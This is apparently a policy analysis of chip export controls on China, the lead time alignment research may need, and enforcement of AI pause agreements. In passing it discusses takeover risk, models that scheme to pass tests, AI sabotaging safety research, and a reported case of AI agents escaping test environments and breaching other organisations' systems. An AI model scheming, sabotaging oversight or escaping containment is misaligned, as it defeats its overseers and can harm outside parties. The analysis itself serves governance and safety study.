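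Chinese firms probably gained access to more chips by renting them than by smuggling them. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, some of it perhaps in data centres outside China. If the Jefferies forecast is right and a chip costs $50,000, the new rule would block the sale of 880,000 to 1.2 million chips a year. Some of those would have gone to customers with no link to China, but even a quarter of the total would exceed the median smuggling estimate.

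Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

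The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on that many chips.

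The limit applies separately to each data centre, or group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could still rent small clusters in several places to run experiments or serve customers. The rule also exempts systems that recommend videos or products. The same chips can train a language model, so BIS will depend on data centres to report honestly what their customers do. Because BIS will consider licences case by case, a future administration could approve many without changing the rule.

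### Machines that China can still buy

The coalition has never fully denied China immersion DUV machines. Under Dutch licences, ASML can still sell China the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips. By Chiu's count, China now relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. CNAS (2025) argues that more machines would help China offset the lower quality of its chips by making more of them.

Part of the problem is that the controls depend on what buyers say they will make. A fab that claims to need a machine for car chips can later use it for AI chips, and inspectors may not find out. AEI recommends instead regulating each machine by what it can make, with a presumption against selling any lithography machine to China.

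### Is the coalition as strong as its weakest member?

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each have a 95% chance of staying in a given year, rather than the 98% in the previous section's example. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stay is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

The chance that all of them stay for five years is only 28%, so on these numbers the coalition looks fragile even though each member is reliable.

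Some departures from the coalition would do more damage than others. Japanese and US companies make similar etching tools, so if Japan began selling them freely, a US ban on the same kinds of tool would achieve little. But a fab needs every step of the process, and China would still lack EUV machines. A Dutch departure would give China access to those machines, removing the obstacle it is likely to take longest to overcome by itself. For finished AI chips, the US government matters most, because US companies design the best ones.

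The five decisions also depend on one another. While Washington presses its allies, leaving is expensive. If Washington gave up the controls, its allies would have little reason to keep losing sales. Suppose each ally has a 99% chance of staying if the United States stays, but only a 19% chance if it leaves. Each ally's overall chance of staying is still 95%:

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95.

The chance that all five stay in a given year is now 0.95 × 0.99⁴, or about 91%, and the chance that they all stay for five years rises from 28% to 63%. But the chance that all five leave in the same year also rises, from about one in three million to about 2%. US pressure therefore makes departures rarer but a complete collapse much more likely than if each country decided alone.

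US pressure on allies can also backfire. The MATCH Act might bring the Dutch rules into line, or it might convince several allies at once that Washington is a bigger problem than China. The pipeline sanctions had a similar effect in 1982. The example uses 99% on the assumption that the United States doesn't push that hard.

### How long denial might last

The best guide to how long limits on finished chips will last is the US government's record. It eased its export limits twice in the 50 months after October 2022, first for the H20 and then for the H200. At that rate, there is an even chance of another easing within about 17 months. Neither change covered Nvidia's best chips, so the ban on those may last longer. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills before Congress, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, or until about mid-2028 if it passes this month. The new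 president who takes office in January 2029 could continue or drop the ban.

The EUV block has been much steadier. The previous section considered a coalition whose yearly risk of breakdown was equally likely to be 5% or 20%. After seven years without a breakdown, 5% is more than three times as likely as 20%, and the expected risk for the next year falls from 12.5% to about 8.5%. If the risk stays there, the block has an even chance of lasting almost eight more years, until about 2034. It would have an even chance of lasting three more years at 20%, and 13 at 5%, by which time China may well have its own machines.

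A real denial period for immersion DUV has not yet begun. It could start around May 2027 if the MATCH Act passes this month and the allies comply. It would end when Chinese machines could do the same work, which might be as early as 2028, based on UBS's forecast for high-volume production, or as late as 2036, based on the AI Futures Project's machine-to-machine estimate.

| Item | Denial so far | Further denial that the evidence supports |
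|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best chips | 4 years, with smuggling and renting | 1–3 years |
| Chips a generation or more behind | Intermittent | A few months to 2 years |
| EUV machines | 7 years | 3–13 years, with 8 as a rough middle |
| Immersion DUV machines | Partial | None under present rules; 1–9 years from 2027 if the allies stop all sales |

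## How much lead time does alignment research need?

The ban on selling Nvidia's best chips to China may last only one to three more years, but that could be long enough for a strategy that needs a lead only briefly. A company or country that is ahead in AI could slow down shortly before its systems become dangerous and use its lead for alignment research. A leader nine months ahead could stop improving its AI's capabilities for up to nine months before its rival caught up. Denying China chips lengthens the lead, which gives the leader more time for this research.

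A leader could stop at any point, but supporters usually want it to stop late, when AI can do much of the safety research itself:

1. The leader keeps improving its AI until it could take over most AI research.
2. It then stops, monitors the AI closely and has it work on alignment.
3. Researchers test whether the AI is trustworthy enough to manage the development of its successors.
4. If it is, they hand over that job while some of the lead remains, because the AI will also need time to make its successors safe.

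### Plans with different amounts of time

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans. Each needs less political will than the one before it and leaves less time for safety work.

| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments agree to slow AI development | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1–3 years |
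| C | The leading company uses its own lead | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team works on safety inside a company that keeps racing | Almost none |
| E | Hardly anyone makes an effort | None |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are tentative personal judgements, and the Plan A estimate has since risen to about 19%.

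These numbers don't show how much risk each extra month removes, because Plan A also assumes strong international cooperation, far more investment in safety and a controlled pace of development. Those conditions account for some of the difference between 45% and 7%, and a company that had ten years to itself without them might not get the same benefit.

The AI Futures Project uses the same letters for its own version of the plans. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the project's blog, Marsh calls Plan B "burn the lead". The United States would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI it could still control, and then use the lead for automated alignment research. It would also sabotage projects that refused to cooperate, including Chinese ones.

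Marsh considers Plan A much safer than Plan B, partly because Plan B has no good way to end the race. The United States could use its AI to impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems before it knew they were trustworthy. China might anticipate this and escalate, possibly to war. The two countries could still make a deal later, but by then there would be more chips to track and less trust.

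In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so neither needs a ten-year lead over the other.

### What Anthropic wants

Anthropic wants a US lead over China that falls within the range of Plan B. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for US competition with China. In the better one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying US models, and US models are 12–24 months ahead by 2028. In the worse one, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that the US lead in May 2026 was "at least several months".

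Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. But it wants a lead over China mostly for other purposes, such as military advantage, bargaining power with Beijing, and time for democracies to set rules for AI. It doesn't commit to spending the lead on alignment. In its better scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, whereas pausing for safety work would shrink it.

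Since then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for legislation, including outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait.

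The effect of the wait depends on how much AI research relies on the newest model. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates this effect with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to five months later. Both figures are medians of wide ranges.

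If only US companies waited, a five-month delay would use up most of their average seven-month lead over China and exceed the four-month lead found in some recent measurements. The United States could probably manage the wait Amodei proposes, but might then have little time left for a longer pause.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept it up. Anthropic also postponed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued.

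Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström optimistically assumes that AI would go through six more generations once it began improving itself rapidly, so the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

### What researchers could do in three months, a year or ten years

In three months, a company could do little more than look for problems in a model it had already built and fix the ones it found. In one approach described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers audit the model with many methods at once, including studying its internal workings. If they find signs of misalignment, they make a quick guess at the cause, undo as much of the final training as necessary and try again. They repeat this until the model seems well aligned, or until it keeps failing in the same ways and they need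 a new plan. If each round took two weeks, they would have time for about six.

A year would leave more time to study why models become misaligned. The hardest problem is scheming, in which an AI behaves well in tests because it is hiding other goals. Researchers could deliberately train models to scheme and see which methods detect or prevent it. They would then need to find out whether those methods also work on models that started scheming without being trained to. AI would do much of the research, so people would have to check that it wasn't sabotaging the results.

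With ten years, developers could increase capabilities in small steps and study each new model before building the next. They could also try much slower approaches, such as emulating human brains on computers so that minds derived from humans could supervise AI at its own speed. Emulation might take three to five years even with a huge budget and a lot of help from powerful AI.

### Would that be enough?

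Nobody has shown that three months or a year of lead time would be enough. Researchers can test how today's models behave, but they can't yet test a method on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A model might also pass every test because it schemes well. Even Plan C's designers think an AI takeover is arguably the plan's most likely outcome.

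Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, even if AI speeds up the research. Since the US lead is much shorter, Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, and to use its lead for safety work only if the talks fail. Amodei thinks the risks can be "very small" with the right choices, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

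Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives the best defence of a short pause. Alexander agrees that a global pause, ideally lasting decades, would be much better, but argues that if nobody can arrange one, the alternative to a pause of two or six months is no pause. Those months would also be unusually productive, Alexander argues, because researchers could use AI just short of superintelligence. In a pause of the same length today, researchers would have much weaker AI to help them.

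How productive the months would be depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If AI made all alignment research ten times as fast, six months would produce as much as five years at today's pace. But if people spend half of today's research time checking and understanding results, and AI makes only the other half ten times as fast, research overall would be only 1.8 times as fast. Six months would then produce as much as about 11 months do today.

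Faster research would also help the rival. If AI tripled the speed of Chinese AI development, a seven-month lead would last only a little over two months. The leader could still do seven months' worth of alignment research in that time if AI tripled the speed of that research too. It would get less done if alignment research were harder to automate than capabilities research, which seems likely because developers can measure whether a model has become better at coding much more easily than whether it has become trustworthy.

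### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

A lead gives a company the option to slow down, but the company could instead keep going, because being further ahead brings more customers and might bring lasting power over its rivals. The US government could have similar reasons to press on. Alexander accepts that the strategy depends on getting companies to care about alignment beforehand and making sure they then use their lead to slow down.

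The leader may also have a US competitor just behind it. Suppose one US company is two months ahead of another and seven months ahead of the best Chinese company. Denying China chips could turn the seven months into 12, but the leader would still have only two months before its US competitor caught up. To use the whole lead over China, the US companies would have to slow down together, either by agreement or because the government made them. In Alexander's version of the strategy, the companies that care about alignment coordinate a pause, which can last only as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't care about it.

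So far companies have slowed down only a little. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months after its AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. This shows that a company will accept a delay when something has visibly gone wrong, but a company using its lead for alignment research would have to accept one even when its newest model seemed to be working well.

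Defenders of export controls correctly reply that a leader with no lead can't slow down even if it wants to, but a longer lead could also make an agreement harder to reach. Marsh points out that China has more reason to negotiate if it expects to lose the race, while the United States has less reason if it expects to win. Restricting China's chips further would therefore help if China were the reluctant side, but could do harm if the United States were. Staff at the AI Futures Project disagree about whether export controls are good overall.

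### Spending chips instead of months

The leader could also use its extra chips for safety without stopping. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, so the US lab's research is only about 1.9 times as fast.

The US lab could therefore cut its capabilities research to the Chinese lab's level and keep its lead, leaving about 70% of its compute for safety work and customers. It could instead spend twice as much compute on capabilities research as the Chinese lab. By the same estimate, it would then progress about 1.4 times as fast and still have more than 40% of its compute left.

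The US lab could gain more time by slowing to the Chinese lab's speed than its lead alone would give it. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away at the US lab's full speed. At the Chinese lab's speed it would be 3.8 years away, so the US lab would gain 1.8 years without losing any of its lead. Chip denial would have to last the whole 3.8 years, though, because the US lab would need to speed up again if China got more chips.

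The calculation assumes that Chinese labs make progress independently. If US labs had been progressing 1.9 times as fast, their lead should have grown a lot since 2023, and it hasn't. If that is because Chinese labs copy US ones, a US slowdown would slow China too, as long as US companies kept their best models and methods secret. Parrack warns that the US lead is illusory if other countries can steal a model's weights or distil it, and that US labs aren't on course to protect themselves against a government's hackers. The labs would have to use some of the time gained to improve their security.

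### When the lead has to exist

The United States needs a lead from when AI is about to become dangerous until the safety work is done, not for decades. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that is right and the leader needs one year for safety work, the lead must last until about the end of 2029. If the critical moment comes in 2030, as it does in *AI 2040* without an agreement, it must last until the end of 2031.

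With the 10% yearly risk of collapse estimated earlier, the supplier coalition has a 73% chance of lasting until the end of 2029 and a 59% chance of lasting until the end of 2031. If dangerous AI doesn't arrive until 2035, the coalition would have to last until the end of 2036, and the chance falls to 35%. By then China may be making 7 nm chips on its own machines.

Suppliers have to start refusing sales well before the critical moment, because a gap in chips takes years to build. Even a short lapse near the end could do a lot of damage, since Nvidia's licensed H200 sales in one quarter of 2026 supplied enough chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

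### How much time a chip gap can provide

The delay formula also gives the compute gap each plan needs. To lead by *t* years, a developer needs (*g* × *a*)ᵗ times as much compute as its rival, where *g* is the yearly growth in the rival's compute and *a* is algorithmic progress. The highest value of *g* × *a* in this table, 50, would explain a seven-month lead if the gap were tenfold.

| Lead needed | Gap if *g* × *a* is 3 | Gap if it is 7.5 | Gap if it is 50 |
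|---|---|---|---|
| 2–9 months (Plan C) | 1.2–2.3 times | 1.4–4.5 times | 1.9–19 times |
| 12–24 months (Anthropic's aim) | 3–9 times | 7.5–56 times | 50–2,500 times |
| 1–3 years (Plan B) | 3–27 times | 7.5–420 times | 50–125,000 times |
| 10 years (Plan A) | 59,000 times | 560 million times | 10¹⁷ times |

Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its controls. That would allow a lead of 26 months in the slowest case, 14 months in the middle one and seven months in the fastest. This gap could provide most or all of the lead time in Plan C. It would reach Anthropic's target only if *g* × *a* is well below 50, which may require the United States to prevent copying as well as chip sales. No plausible compute gap would provide a ten-year lead.

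Chip denial accounts for only part of these leads. Suppose China would have a third of US compute if it could buy chips freely, but has a tenth under denial. Denial then adds 13 months to the lead in the slowest case, seven in the middle one and four in the fastest. Four months would be a large addition to a company's lead under Plan C, but even 13 months would barely meet the minimum for Plan B.

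The gap between individual labs may matter more than the gap between countries. With Parrack's estimate of 3.5 times as much compute per lab and a *g* × *a* of 7.5, the formula gives a lead of 7.5 months, close to the average Epoch AI has measured. If two equally large US labs pooled their compute, their lead would rise to nearly 12 months. Halving the Chinese lab's compute would have the same effect, but pooling wouldn't depend on the Netherlands, Japan or anyone else refusing to sell.

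## How long must chip control last to enforce a pause?

No plausible compute gap gives a developer a ten-year lead, so a ten-year pause works only if the developer's rivals stop too. How long governments must control chips to enforce the pause depends on whether China joins it.

### With China or without it

If China doesn't join a pause, the countries that do have to deny it chips for as long as the pause lasts, because their existing lead wouldn't help for long. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to an estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

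Chip controls would then have to stop China from going further. But by the earlier estimates, a tenfold gap in compute lasts only about two years, or about six if China has to find every algorithmic improvement itself. By the mid-2030s, China may also be making 7 nm chips with its own chipmaking machines. A pause without China could therefore fail within a few years even if every supplier kept following the controls.

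If China joins a pause, it can be allowed to own chips, but each side needs to know where the other's chips are, what they are used for and how many more the fabs produce. Chinese lithography machines would end other countries' ability to deny China chips, but a pause could continue as long as inspectors could count the chips leaving Chinese fabs. The machines would make it easier for China to quit, because quitting would no longer cut off its chip supply.

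Other countries could still break the pause. Scher and colleagues expect that a deal between only the United States and China would fail in a couple of years, when the next developer caught up. Members would therefore keep restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. China would in effect join the supplier coalition, and the countries still under controls would have much weaker chip industries than China's.

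| Who pauses | What has to last | How long the pause might hold |
|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Its lead over China | About six months |
| The United States and its allies, with China denied chips | Denial | Two to six years, for a tenfold gap |
| The United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere | Their joint lead over everyone else | A couple of years |
| The United States and China, with enforcement everywhere | Shared knowledge of all large stocks of chips, and denial for non-members | As long as both remain willing and the limits still work |

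### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft sets limits on how much compute a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

The upper limit on training compute is strict. DeepSeek used about four times the limit to train R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and Anthropic's chief science officer thinks a developer might need up to a hundred times the limit to stay at the frontier today. People could keep using existing models.

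To enforce the limits, members would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues reject the easier option of tracking only new chips. Although new chips will soon far outnumber old ones, a secret training run depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

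The draft's limit on unmonitored clusters supports its limits on training by making illegal runs slow. At 40% of full speed, the largest cluster that people could keep unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP but about five years to reach 10²⁴.

Members would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to interview them regularly. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

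The draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Before lifting the restrictions, leaders might want to see alignment researchers solve problems reliably for years and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence. Countries that sign would therefore have to accept chip control without knowing how long it must last.

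### Why the training limit has to keep falling

A limit on compute blocks a given capability only while that capability needs more compute than the limit allows. If algorithmic progress divides the requirement by *a* each year, a limit that starts at *L* has to fall to

*L* / *a*ᵗ

after *t* years to block the same capability. With *a* at 3, it must fall 3⁵ = 243-fold in five years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any monitoring. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about a week.

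| Years into the pause | Limit if *a* stays at 3 | Limit if *a* falls to 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²³ |
| 10 | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10²² |
| 20 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10²¹ |

A single H100 can perform 3 × 10¹⁴ operations in under a second, so threefold progress surely can't continue for 20 years. But the pause would become hard to enforce long before then.

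The draft's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. A capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP at the start therefore falls below the monitored range after

ln(100) / ln(*a*)

years. This is 4.2 years at threefold progress and just over a year at 60-fold progress, the top of the published range. For the capability to stay in the monitored range for ten years, *a* must be no more than 1.6. For 20 years, it must be no more than 1.26.

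This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. Slowing *a* from 3 to 1.26 would mean stopping most of the progress researchers now make. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, thinks governments would need some research restrictions for any pause longer than a few months.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might get no warning of a similar discovery during a pause. The original transformer experiments took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in under two hours. Chip control can't prevent a discovery that needs so little compute, so the restrictions have to apply to researchers.

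Monitoring research would work much less well if AI could do the research. Governments can interview a few thousand scientists, but they would then also have to watch every computer capable of running an AI researcher.

### Which losses governments couldn't reverse

A pause may become impossible before governments decide they want one. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen and judges how hard each would be to undo.

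| How hard to reverse | What happens |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; researchers invent much more efficient kinds of AI; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model, or one that can survive and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; chip production spreads to too many places; developers learn to train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; the world's politics change, for example through a war between the United States and China |
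| Reversible | Developers get around the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |

Algorithmic progress could be worse for a pause than losing the chokepoint, because governments could, with great effort, find hidden chips or inspect additional fabs, but they couldn't make researchers forget an algorithm.

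There is no reliable way to get rid of a dangerous model once it has been trained. Developers copy a model onto many machines as they train it and save many intermediate versions. Even an honest company would have no way to prove to a rival government that it had deleted them all. Inspectors would then have to control the few chips needed to run the model as well as the thousands needed to train it. A pause is therefore much easier to enforce if it starts before anyone has trained such a model.

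Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few fabs make them. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find, since they leave no reliable records. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours if they were all H100s in one hidden data centre. Governments that expect a pause might also hide chips in advance.

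Barnett therefore mostly recommends steps that governments could take now. They could require new chips to report their location in order to function, encourage small customers to rent chips instead of buying them, and sell chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections. These measures would keep a later pause possible without committing anyone to it. Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can predict exactly when it will be too late.

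### A ten-year slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A* would hold back superintelligence for a fixed period, from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends it as the least bad plan it knows of.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the United States and China gain control of the chips:

1. They require the companies that design and make AI chips to send new ones only to licensed customers, and each side audits the other's supply.
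2. They trace existing chips through customer records and other evidence. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. They move these chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, and install equipment that shows what the chips are doing.

Companies keep training better models, unlike under MIRI's draft. The two governments raise the permitted level of capability together until the mid-2030s, then hold it at about the level of the best human experts. These AIs spend several years on alignment research, under heavy guard. Around 2040, when people are confident that the AIs are trustworthy, they give the AIs some powers that protect the peace, such as control of nuclear weapons.

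The project considered and rejected a complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons. The deal would probably fall apart within years or decades, restarting the race under possibly worse conditions, and a longer pause would give secret projects more time to succeed. If the time is going to run out anyway, the project would rather use it to study AIs close to the dangerous ones. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a co-author's defence of the scenario, argues that the amount of relevant safety work matters more than the length of the slowdown.

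One practical advantage of a shutdown is that governments wouldn't need to see one another's algorithms, because there would be no large-scale AI research. *AI 2040 transparency plan* says declarations of compute and physical inspections could enforce a shutdown. Plan A instead makes companies publish their algorithms so that outsiders can check whether new models are safe.

### What a hidden project could do

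About 1.5% of chips would remain untraced, and either government might secretly use its share to build superintelligence. The AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence (quoted by a reader in *Additional research for Plan A*). Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that they are found later.

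In the version of the scenario where China cheats, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The project could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than a week and could easily train a model like today's best ones.

The project nevertheless expects it to take more than a decade to reach superintelligence, although the leading companies were only about a year away when the deal began. This is because research also takes compute. A Plan A author, replying to a reader of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, says a covert project would have about a thirtieth of each leading lab's compute before the deal.

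An estimate of a little over ten years can be roughly checked with Greenblatt's formula for research speed, from the section on leads. With equally good researchers and a thirtieth of the compute, the covert project would work 22% as fast as the leader, so a year of the leader's work would take it 4.6 years. But by 2030 AI would be doing much of the research, and running it takes chips too. If the covert project also had a thirtieth of the labour, the same work would take 30 years. The estimate is plausible, but it depends heavily on how much of the work people can still do.

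How long chip control must last also depends on what the covert project can learn from everyone else. Under Plan A, it could read the published algorithms. The AI Futures Project wants most of the permitted progress to come from adding chips, because a secret project can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm.

The same Plan A author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the best human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal dissolves or becomes much less effective by then at about 50%. Better methods of finding hidden chips would therefore address only the smaller risk.

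### How likely is the agreement to last?

The 50% is a rounded figure. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the scenario's own analysis gives roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the survival formula gives a yearly risk of

1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 6.3%.

The risk may be higher at first. One of the scenario's authors has put it at roughly 35–40% over the first five years, with wide error bars, and attributes about half of that to the deal ending and half to it becoming ineffective. A constant risk of 6.3% a year would add up to only 28% over five years. The two estimates are consistent if the yearly risk is 9% for the first five years and 3.6% after that, once governments have got used to the deal.

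| Yearly risk | Survives 3 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% throughout | 82% | 52% | 27% |
| 9% for five years, then 3.6% | 75% | 52% | 36% |
| 10%, the middle estimate from past coalitions | 73% | 35% | 12% |

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, describes measures intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while countries set up international institutions to oversee AI. On these figures, an agreement would have between a one-in-eight and a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. MIRI's halt might have to last even longer.

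Arms control offers precedents for both lasting agreements and early collapse. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades, until Russia's war in Ukraine, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under START despite deep distrust. But under Plan A, China would learn how to build better AI, whereas each side in START could inspect the other's missiles without learning how to build better ones.

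Friedman thinks this would make the deal very hard to reach. China has most to gain from access to US algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the US is least likely to make. China would see a deal that preserved the US lead as containment. Inspections can detect cheating but don't give a country a reason to stay in the deal. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have to agree, and each could demand something in return.

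*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that China is losing the race and will see how bad its position is as AI improves. That could explain why China would sign, but not why a US president who expected to win would sign, or why a later one would keep to the deal. The people who wrote Plan A think it is unlikely to happen. According to Friedman, they individually give it a 3–15% chance.

Inspections may not be ready in time either. Astral Codex Ten says the necessary technology would take one or two years to develop, but Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track. If a deal began in 2029, governments would have about two years to get inspections ready.

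### What happens if the pause breaks down

If the deal has about an even chance of failing, the condition of the world when it fails matters a great deal. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, argues that Plan A could make a breakdown much more dangerous.

The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds it up further. Plan A holds back software but lets companies keep building data centres. In Forethought's reading of the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be 5² = 25 times as fast as in 2030, so one that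 would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, the explosion would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast as in 2030 and would take less than a day.

Developers could also immediately start using the published but forbidden algorithms. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

These speeds are probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that more chips can't speed up some work, because researchers have to wait for the result of one trial before starting the next. If even a tenth of the year's work can't go faster, the explosion takes at least 37 days, which would still leave governments very little time to respond.

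The AI Futures Project recognises the problem and, to deter anyone from leaving the pause, proposes that if the United States or China cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's compute. Nearly all US data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and nearly all of China's would be in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them an encrypted message.

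Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres could expect to lose its own. To stop the rival from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy fabs and automated factories, which by then would make up most of the economy. Nvidia's lobbying has already helped relax export controls. Far more money would be at stake in this decision, and a few days of hesitation could be too long.

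The project also argues that extra chips make the slowdown itself safer. With plenty of compute, developers can get more capability from large models that reason in readable text, so they don't need more efficient designs whose reasoning people can't follow. Forethought agrees that this is a big advantage. Its alternative is to stop building chips and fabs and let software improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could add chips later, but scrapping chips that companies had already built would be very hard.

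Freezing the number of chips would bring back the falling training limit, though, because every software improvement would reduce the compute a hidden project needed, and improvements leak. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work only at large scale or on specialised hardware, which a small secret project couldn't use. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but leans towards starting with software.

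Governments could go further and scrap both their AI chips and the supply chain that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that anyone who wanted to build superintelligence might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. Even if the agreement collapsed, other countries would have years to notice new fabs and respond, compared with perhaps days or weeks under Plan A. Because suppliers would have nothing to sell, the chokepoint would also depend much less on their willingness to turn down sales.

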